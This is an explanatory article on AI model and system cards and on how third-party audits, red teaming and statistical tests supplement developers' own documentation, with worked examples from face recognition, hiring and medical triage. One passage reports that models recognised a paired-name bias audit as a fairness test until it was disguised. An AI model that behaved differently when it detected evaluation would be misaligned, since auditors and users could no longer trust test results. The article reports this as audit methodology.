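# Third-party audits and adversarial testing by non-technical people as complements to AI model documentation

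## What is model documentation, and why did its inventors ask for outside testing too?

Model documentation is a written account, usually by the developer, of what an AI model is for, what data went into it, how it was tested and where it performs badly. The two usual forms are the model card, a short document about a single model, and the system card, a longer one about a whole product and its safeguards. Outsiders can check and add to that account through third-party audits, in which people independent of the developer examine a system, and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it fail.

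Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted online in 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. They objected that hospitals, employers and police forces were using trained models with almost no information about how well those models worked, and that people discovered faults only after someone had been hurt. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Other industries already documented their products more thoroughly. Makers of electronic parts publish datasheets on how a component behaves under different test conditions, and since 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration has required drug companies to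 break down trial results by age, race and gender.

The model card was meant to do the same for AI in one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues gave it nine sections and filled them in for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Part | What belongs there | The smile-detector card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact address | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto; 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
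| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for reading emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Likely to matter: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting, humidity. Tested: gender and age |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates with 95% confidence intervals |
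| Evaluation data | Test data and the reason for choosing it | Test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same for the training data, where possible | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps against them | All faces belong to public figures |
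| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, advice to users | No results for race or skin type; only two gender classes |

The breakdown by group is the most important part of the format. Among photos the detector marked as smiling, the share in which the person was not smiling (the false discovery rate) was much higher for older men than for any other group. The detector also missed a larger share of men's real smiles than of women's. A single accuracy figure for all faces would have hidden both differences. Readers know about another gap only because Mitchell and colleagues disclosed it. They listed race and skin type as likely to matter but reported results for neither, because no public set of smiling faces carried those labels.

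They also left developers considerable discretion. A company that could not share its training data, because the data were proprietary or under a confidentiality agreement, had to give only basic facts about the groups represented in the data. Developers also did not have to reveal trade secrets under "model details". Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its card. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) relayed a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than they serve the people affected.

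### From one model to a whole product

A product usually contains more than one model, and the same model can do different jobs in different products. An image classifier might flag harmful pictures in one product and help choose which posts a person sees in another, so a reader learns little about either product from a card for the classifier alone. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) made this argument and introduced a pilot card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta acknowledged that such a card goes out of date as the system changes, and that too much detail could help attackers.

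OpenAI soon used the name somewhat differently. Its *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023), about an image generator, covered red teaming by outside experts, evaluations of the main risks and the measures against them. In a footnote, OpenAI credited model cards and earlier system cards as its inspiration. System cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to a review titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It describes one underlying model released in two forms. The general public gets Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a few vetted partners get Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. A card about the model alone would not show this difference. The document also includes results from outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, so the developer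 itself now reports some of the outside testing that Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

Short model cards are still published too, and the best do what their inventors hoped. In November 2026 OpenAI published one for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, praised the company for publishing the gap. They added that fear of criticism or even liability discourages companies from being this open. Since other makers of these classifiers publish no cards, outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better or worse.

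### The limit that the inventors stated

Mitchell and colleagues recognised that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether intentional or not. They therefore called the card "one transparency tool among many", along with others such as quantitative and qualitative audits by outsiders, adversarial testing by technical and non-technical analysts, and better ways for a wider range of users to give feedback.

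That is a single sentence in the paper's closing discussion, with no account of who would do the work or what access they would need. In current usage, a quantitative audit uses a planned set of tests to estimate rates, such as error rates for different groups. A qualitative audit uses reading, interviews and observation to judge a developer's records, reasoning and practices, or the system's outputs. A non-technical analyst is a tester whose useful knowledge comes from life, work, language or culture rather than engineering.

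The other worked example in the 2018 paper, a model that scores online comments for "toxicity", helps explain why users are on the list. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and some users had found this out before any card existed.

### What counts as an audit

Outside AI, "audit" has a fairly settled meaning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in the 2026 final draft of its *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which an auditor gathers objective evidence and determines how far it satisfies a set of reference requirements, called the audit criteria. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of this for AI, defining an audit as an independent assessment of a specific, named target against stated expectations, with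 accountability as its purpose. The expectations can be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in US hiring, under which regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the highest group's.

*Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" to mean the assessment that someone runs on the model, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks), a red-teaming exercise or a user study, and "audit" to mean the formal process around it. The smile detector's false discovery rate for older men is an evaluation result. It would become an audit finding if somebody separate from the builders compared it with a predefined limit.

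Much of what people call AI auditing involves measuring a system, often usefully, but without a standard that the system could meet or fail. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, observed that people use the word "audit" for everything from journalists' tests of systems they cannot see inside to a company's own checks before launch. They proposed a much stricter "criterion audit", in which a trained, independent auditor with formal access judges a system against published criteria and reaches a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. This definition would exclude many of the best-known outside investigations, which Birhane and colleagues count as audits. Lam and colleagues work at an auditing company, so they have a commercial interest in requiring professional auditors. Their demand for published criteria is still sound, because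 without them a reader cannot know what would have counted as a bad result.

Red teaming is even looser. The US military was using the term by the 1960s for a team that played the Soviet side, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In AI, it means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its faults. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) distinguishes directed evaluation, which runs a fixed set of prompts to check for known risks, from exploratory evaluation, an open-ended search for risks that nobody has yet described. Red teaming is a form of exploratory evaluation. The testers need not be specialists. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming, in which members of the public test a system under controlled conditions to complement expert work.

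The term "red teaming" is now applied so widely that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls its current meaning overly broad. Red teaming alone is no substitute for an audit. If a red team gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, it has proved that the fault exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it or how many other faults remain.

### Who does the auditing

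*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. The developer's own staff carry out first-party audits. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, which made headlines in 2018 partly because companies rarely disclose such reviews. Contractors carry out second-party audits. Third-party auditors have no contractual relationship with the organisation. For example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that predicts reoffending and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) add user audits, a less structured kind of third-party audit in which ordinary users choose what to test and judge what counts as harm.

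The more independent auditors are, the less access they tend to have to the system. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, the researcher Costanza-Chock said that contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, whereas third parties publish what they find but have the least access.

The labels can be misleading. The recruitment company pymetrics marketed a study of its candidate-screening product as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter. By the definitions above, it was a second-party audit. Usage also varies between fields. ISO defines a second party as a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors"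 that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to hire.

### How a self-written document can fail

The most obvious way documentation fails is by omission. A developer may leave out a group, a risk or a result, or publish nothing at all. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a count in which the latter was true of most of the 857 Chinese model releases. The right remedy depends on why the information is missing. If the developer never thought to run a test, adversarial testers and users can supply the missing information, especially people whose language or circumstances the developer did not have in mind. If the developer ran the test and withheld the result, testing the model again may reveal the fault but not that the developer hid it. Discovering that requires a qualitative audit, in which someone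 reads the internal records and questions the staff.

A document can also mislead when every number in it is true, because the developer chose the tests. The smile detector marks a face as smiling when its score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, it marks fewer unsmiling faces by mistake but misses more real smiles. A developer who picks both the threshold and the error rate to report could make the model look better without improving it, which is why Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to explain their choice of measures and thresholds. Developers of today's far larger models have the same freedom. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that AI companies often test different things, and that even when two of them report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings. This doesn't prove bad faith, since there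 can be good reasons for a particular setting. A quantitative audit removes the doubt if the outsider fixes the tests and settings in advance and applies them to every model alike.

Model documentation can also contain plain errors. Anthropic's summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card gave the alignment risk (roughly, the danger that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions) as "low", when the detailed assessment inside put it at "very low". The company corrected this 16 days after publication. The error made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it was, so there is no reason to suspect a motive. In the same round of corrections, Anthropic admitted that it had described a grading change it had not yet made when it ran the tests behind its published scores. Two months earlier, it had corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which had attributed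 a quotation to the wrong model and given an outdated account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Auditors can catch a wrong number by repeating the measurement, but a wrong description is harder to catch because they have to compare the text with the test logs or with the outside group's own report.

All of these checks depend on the outsider seeing the right system and a complete record. Tang (2026) argued in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* that outsiders currently have no way to confirm either.

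## What do developers' own documents leave out, and what do outsiders add?

Developers usually publish much more about what a model can do than about its effects on people and the environment. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured this imbalance. They searched 186 reports that developers had released with new models between 2018 and 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders, for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons, so their results do not cover the safety testing that fills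 much of a modern system card.

Sixteen volunteers scored each report from 0 to 3 for detail on every topic. A 0 meant the report had nothing on the topic, and a 1 meant a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. A 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 meant a result with enough detail for a reader to understand or repeat the test. On 390 items that two volunteers scored separately, their scores were identical 85% of the time.

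Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64 for how thoroughly they documented social impacts. The true difference is smaller than the gap between these averages, and most of it comes from topics that developers skip altogether.

### How much of the gap is real?

The overall average of 0.77 equals the average for universities, even though Reuel and colleagues gave lower averages for every other type of developer: 0.56 for companies, 0.56 for non-profits and 0.36 for government bodies. The counts in the appendices show that the averages by type cover only the reports published at release, which together average about 0.56. The overall average also includes roughly 200 much more detailed results that developers published later.

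Of the 1,302 scores for release reports (186 reports times seven topics), 873 were zeros. Outside studies could rarely score zero because Reuel and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "bias" or "carbon". A paper on bias was therefore scored on bias and not marked down for ignoring labour conditions. Without the zeros, the average for release reports rises from 0.56 to about 1.7, which closes more than half of the gap with the outside studies' average of 2.64.

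The results that developers published after release allow a fairer comparison with the outside studies, because both were included in the data for containing an evaluation. The developers' results averaged about 2. Peer review probably explains some of the remaining gap, since Reuel and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed outside papers, and a reviewer would normally insist on the description of methods that earns a 3.

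They also ran a regression that controlled for the year, the developer, its country and whether the model was open, and the gap remained. The odds that a developer's entry would reach a given level of detail were about a ninth of those for an outside entry on financial costs, and about a hundredth on unequal performance. But the regression used the same scores, including the zeros, so it can't remove the problem. It also doesn't support their statement that the gap holds for all seven topics, because they had no outside entries on labour to compare.

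The zeros still matter because someone who has only the release report learns nothing about two-thirds of these topics. The table shows separately how often developers left a topic out and how much they wrote when they addressed one. The averages in its third column are derived from the quarterly scores and counts of zeros that Reuel and colleagues published.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it (of 186) | Average detail in the others (out of 3) | Outside entries |
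| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) | 2.1 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 121 (65%) | 2.0 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 109 (59%) | 1.6 | 154 |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) | 1.6 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 100 (54%) | 1.2 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 171 (92%) | 1.5 | 0 |

Developers who tested for bias tended to describe the test fairly well. Outside entries on financial costs averaged only about 1, so they were no more detailed than those of developers who reported something. Only 8.06% of release reports covered labour, and outsiders added nothing on that topic.

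Reuel and colleagues scored how much a report disclosed, not whether its method was sound, so a well-described bias test that recognised only two genders could still get a high score of 3. They also used "third party" loosely, counting results that a company published for a rival's model beside its own, even though the company had an obvious interest in them. Most of the outside sources are evaluations rather than audits.

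### Outsiders choose their subjects too

About half of the outside entries concern sensitive content, the topic that developers also cover most often. Outsiders also favour famous models, so the developer's document may be almost the only source of information about a little-known one. Reuel and colleagues found 127 outside entries on sensitive content for Google's models and one for EuroLLM, a European academic model. That was EuroLLM's only outside evaluation on any of the seven topics, although its developers had reported on unequal performance in full detail, and also on environmental impact and financial costs.

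Well-known models also have gaps in coverage. Anthropic's models had 101 outside entries on sensitive content but none on environmental costs, which the company's own nine release reports also omitted. More outside research of the same kind would not have filled that gap, because researchers mostly study what they can observe by using a model.

### Why developers report less than they could

Environmental reporting shows that developers leave some information out by choice, since companies that once published environmental figures knew how to produce them. The average score for this reporting was 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, between 0.7 and 0.8 in the second half of 2024, and below 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2022 average covers only four models and later quarters include many developers who were new to the field.

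The other topics don't show a steady decline. The average for all seven topics fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. Bias reporting rose from 0.32 to 1.09 over the same two quarters. Comparing a company with its own past is more informative, because a changing mix of developers can't affect the result. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only mentioned them vaguely for the latest release that Reuel and colleagues examined.

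They interviewed ten people about the reasons. One company employee called bias "not a priority right now" and said the company downplayed it because of the political climate. Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies left it out to avoid looking bad. The first employee said evaluations often go ahead only when they help sell the product, affect business measures or are legally required. Sensitive content gets more attention because an offensive output can embarrass a company in public.

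Others gave practical reasons, including too few staff and a lack of good methods for most of the topics. These reasons are plausible for privacy and labour, where reporting was always thin, but weak for environmental costs.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the scores. Reuel and colleagues recruited the ten anonymous interviewees through their own professional contacts. They describe the group as representatives of model developers, but two worked or studied at universities and one worked for a civil society organisation. Ten people can suggest motives but can't show how common those motives are. Several of the researchers disclosed that they belong to organisations whose models or evaluations are in the data.

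Some information comes out only after many customers have already chosen a model. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it, and environmental figures for Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.0 came out between six and eighteen months late.

### Other surveys find the same imbalance

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often only superficially. Even where the information existed, it was difficult to compare across cards because developers had put usage information under 97 different headings.

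A larger survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It covered the 500 most-downloaded models on the same site in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields. That figure is generous because the survey relied on safety-related keywords, which a card can contain without reporting a test. Many cards contained a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without details of what the developer had tried, what went wrong or under which kind of attack. A reader can't check such a warning, and it would be true of almost any language model.

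The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance language a model's card contained, while who developed the model mattered a good deal. Users evidently don't abandon a model because its card is thin, so developers have little commercial reason to improve it.

The surveys of Hugging Face cards provide little information about the largest companies, several of which keep their main models closed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each disclosed about its leading model, from the training data to the model's use after release. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

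The Index's average fell 17 points from 58 the year before, but this drop does not reliably measure growing secrecy. Only nine of the 100 questions were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues had deliberately made several of the others stricter. Companies also cooperated less. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. A few disclosures did disappear. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

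Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results on release, and just three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Two provided the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the capability tests, and only IBM did so for the risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities because good results help to sell a model, while published risks could be used against the company in court.

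Like the documents they grade, transparency scores depend heavily on who chose the questions. Mamirov and colleagues also graded 50 models and put xAI among the best providers, at about 80%, while the Index put it joint last. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to critical risks and safety evaluation, whereas 34 of the Index's 100 questions cover data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. The timing differed too. The Index assessed Grok 3, and the Index team wrote in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* that xAI shared no information about its models' risks. Mamirov and colleagues had also read the card for the later Grok 4.1, which covered refusals and dangerous uses at length.

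The Index's scores may be more reliable than those of Mamirov and colleagues. Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the result. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each disclosure was detailed, superficial or absent, and reported no comparison with human graders. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent for the easier job of finding disclosures, it found information that people had missed, but also irrelevant material that experts had to remove.

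### The facts that only developers hold

Outsiders can test a model's behaviour without much help, but they can't reconstruct how a company built it. The surveys by Reuel, Wan and Chae and their colleagues point to a fairly consistent set of facts that only the developer, or sometimes one of its suppliers, can provide.

| Subject | What an outsider may learn alone | What has to be disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
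| Energy, water and carbon | Power used per task, for a model that the outsider can run | Computing used in training, data centre locations, total use |
| Labour | What individual workers report | Numbers, countries, tasks, pay and protections |
| Origin of the data | Whether the model repeats particular texts or personal details | Sources, licences and payments |
| Other models' influence | Similarities in behaviour | Which models produced training data or feedback |
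| Cost of building the model | Prices, and the cost of running a given task | Spending on data, experiments and training |
| Use after release | What users choose to share | Amount of use, by purpose and country |

Developers publish very little about the resources and data used to build their models. Ten of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed none of the environmental information it asked for. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, published energy and water use for training. They were also the only ones to state what their models had cost to build, about $10 million for IBM's and $7–8 million for Writer's. Only IBM listed its licensed data sources.

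Developers of "open-weight" models publish the numbers that make the model run, so anyone can download and test it, but they usually keep the training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a review of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Many developers also train on text written by another company's model, or use such a model to grade their own. Chae and colleagues found that model cards often omit this. When they do, a hospital or school adopting the model can't tell whose judgement about acceptable answers shaped the model's behaviour.

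Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information either. A company that rents computing power may depend on its supplier for energy data. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues complained that some suppliers won't reveal even a data centre's postcode, which is needed to work out how clean its electricity was. Companies that sell models to other businesses may not know how the final customers use them. The Index still awards the point if a developer admits that it lacks the information and names whoever holds it. That seems right, because an outsider then knows whom to ask.

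Figures that developers disclose still need checking. Meta's model card for Llama 4 reported greenhouse gas emissions from training of 1,999 tonnes by one method and zero by another. The first method counts emissions from the electricity grids where the computers stood, and the second credits Meta for the clean energy it buys. Both figures can be correct. Outsiders could not have calculated either one without Meta's records, but they can point out that the zero reflects the company's energy purchases and shows little about how much electricity the training used.

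Outsiders also depend on developers, even to interpret ordinary test scores. Rerunning a benchmark can expose a wrong score, but if the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, and even a correct score would be little evidence of its ability. Ruling this out requires comparing the benchmark with the training data, which usually only the developer can do. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed the overlap.

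## How does an outside audit measure a system?

In a quantitative audit, the auditor turns a claim about a system into tests that could prove the claim wrong. The auditor decides which inputs the claim covers, how to sample them, how to determine the correct answer for each one, and which groups to compare. They then estimate how much of any difference could be due to chance, and write a report that lets other people check the work. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did most of this for three commercial products and is the founding case for outside audits of AI.

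### Gender Shades

In the spring of 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that labelled a photographed face as male or female. Their documentation gave no results on the existing tests for this task. Microsoft said only that its method "may not always be 100% precise". Buolamwini and Gebru therefore tested whether the software worked about equally well for everyone, as a customer would naturally assume.

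The existing collections of test faces were too unbalanced to compare software's accuracy across skin types and genders. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so software could get all of those women wrong and still score above 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and with skin types near the two ends of the range. As a result, darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men each made up between 21% and 30% of the total.

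To set the correct answers, Buolamwini and Gebru determined each politician's gender from their name, title and appearance, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", so that a mistake of one step would rarely put someone in the wrong group.

| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
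| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Even a breakdown by skin type alone would have hidden part of the problem, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men but failed on a third of darker-skinned women.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality might have explained the gap in error rates. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality and the members had a wide range of skin types. The products got 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1% of darker women there wrong, while none got more than 1.6% of lighter men wrong. Picture quality therefore can't account for the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish the cause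 because none of the companies described its training data. The figures also don't measure how often the software would fail on other images, such as security footage. Buolamwini and Gebru expected worse results on those because formal portraits are easy to classify.

The report contains two mistakes. It defines the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which for women would mean the share of faces labelled female that belonged to men. Its figures are consistent only if the error rate is the share of each group that the software got wrong. The 6.0% error rate for lighter-skinned women under Face++ also doesn't fit the other figures in the same table, which imply a rate between 9% and 10%. Neither mistake affects the main finding, and a follow-up audit later retested the same vendors. But they are a good reason to publish raw counts, from which any reader can recalculate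 the rates.

### How much could be luck?

Suppose an auditor runs 400 tests for each of two groups and counts 48 errors in one group and 20 in the other. The error rates are 12% and 5%, so the gap is 7 percentage points. A different random sample would have given a slightly different gap. To estimate how different, the auditor takes each group's error rate, multiplies it by one minus itself and divides by the number of tests, then adds the two results and takes the square root:

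√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.0196, or about 2 points.

This is the standard error. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about 3 to 11 points. If the auditor repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true gap. Zero lies well outside this interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

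With 40 tests per group, 5 errors against 2 give almost the same gap, 7.5 points, but the interval now runs from about −5 to 20. The second group's error rate could be up to 5 points higher than the first's, or the first's could be up to 20 points higher than the second's. Even these limits are approximate, because the formula is rough with so few errors. The audit has not shown that the system is fair, although readers could take a summary of "no significant difference" to mean that it has. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tests, so small groups are expensive to audit properly.

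The result also depends on whether auditors compare error rates or rates of correct results. In the larger example, the first group has 2.4 times as many errors as the other group. But its members get a correct result 88% of the time, against 95% for the other group, a ratio of 0.93. That would pass the four-fifths rule used in US hiring, which sets a threshold of 0.8. New York City's required audits of hiring tools use a similar ratio. Auditors should therefore choose their measure before they see the data.

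A system that makes no errors in an audit may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. By this "rule of three", a system with no failures in 300 random tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the roughly 385 lighter-skinned men, so its true failure rate on similar portraits could be as high as about 0.8%.

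### Changing one thing at a time

The darker and lighter faces in *Gender Shades* belonged to different people, who differed in more than skin type. With text, an auditor can avoid this problem by writing two inputs that are identical except for one attribute. Economists used such paired tests on employers long before anyone used them on chatbots. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

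Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this experiment on 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real US job postings, they made four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 of these and the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, so the gap was 510 out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43.

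None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after Gao and colleagues corrected for testing many models. They describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The results for the newer models are solid, but the older generation consists of a single model.

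A less obvious weakness of paired tests is that a model may recognise them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models the same application under four names and asked for a ranking, with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates every time, but they also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties alone do not show fairness. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran then disguised the test by having the models rank applications of varying quality against each other, rotating the names so that every race appeared equally often at every level of quality. Only 2% of the models' open answers then mentioned a fairness test.

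Across hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a racial difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first moved a candidate up by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any measured racial effect. A hiring audit that always listed the White candidate first could easily have reported this order effect as racial bias.

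The auditors also tested whether their method could detect disparities by planting artificial ones in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted disparity of half a place almost exactly, but couldn't reliably distinguish a tenth of a place from zero. Every auditor who reports finding no bias ought to run a similar test, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the system was fair or the method was too insensitive to detect bias.

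Language models can also give different answers to the same question asked twice, so an auditor who changes a patient's race and sees the answer change may be looking at ordinary randomness. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) measured this "noise floor", the share of answers that change when the same prompt is repeated, and compared it with the share that change when the patient's race or sex is changed. They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on descriptions of people in pain that varied across four races and two sexes.

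None of the 1,386 comparisons in Young and Matthews's main study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, about 70 would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance, even if no model treated anyone differently. They report that the models' pain ratings were the same for all groups to within one point on a ten-point scale, but that their smaller first study could not rule out a gap of around 20 percentage points in decisions about strong opioids. That study had thousands of responses but only six medical cases, and asking about the same case again adds much less information than asking about a new one.

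Any paired design measures only whether a system treats people equally, so a model that overprescribes to everyone passes. In the same audit's second set of cases, which a clinician wrote, the reference answer was always to offer the low dose of an opioid. The White male patient got the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

An audit that finds no problems in how a model handles pain also doesn't show that the model handles other medical decisions well. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an audit by Omar and colleagues that tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for others with the same symptoms.

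### When the correct answer is in doubt

Auditors need to know the right answers to measure a system's errors, though not to compare how it treats different groups. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for medical questions, and soon reported about 40 million daily users. A month later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York published the first independent evaluation of its safety. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 patient scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then tested 16 versions of each scenario, varying details such as race, gender and insurance, for a total of 960 conversations. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it understated the urgency of more than half of the cases that the physicians considered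 emergencies.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the exact figure of 51.6% to 33 misses in 64 responses. The responses came from four scenarios, each in 16 versions, involving either worsening asthma or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Treating the responses as independent gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 64%. The real uncertainty is much larger because the responses aren't independent, as 28 of the 33 misses came from the two asthma scenarios. A physician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

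They then gave the original scenarios to six other models. On the four emergencies, the models understated the urgency 17% of the time with the original wording and multiple-choice answers. When the question was worded as a patient might ask it and the models could answer freely, the rate was 50%. It was 21% when they had to answer the same patient-style question with a single letter. Many of the free answers recommended same-day care, and a visit to the emergency department if a blood test or a symptom got worse. The scoring system had no category for such advice, so it counted as a failure.

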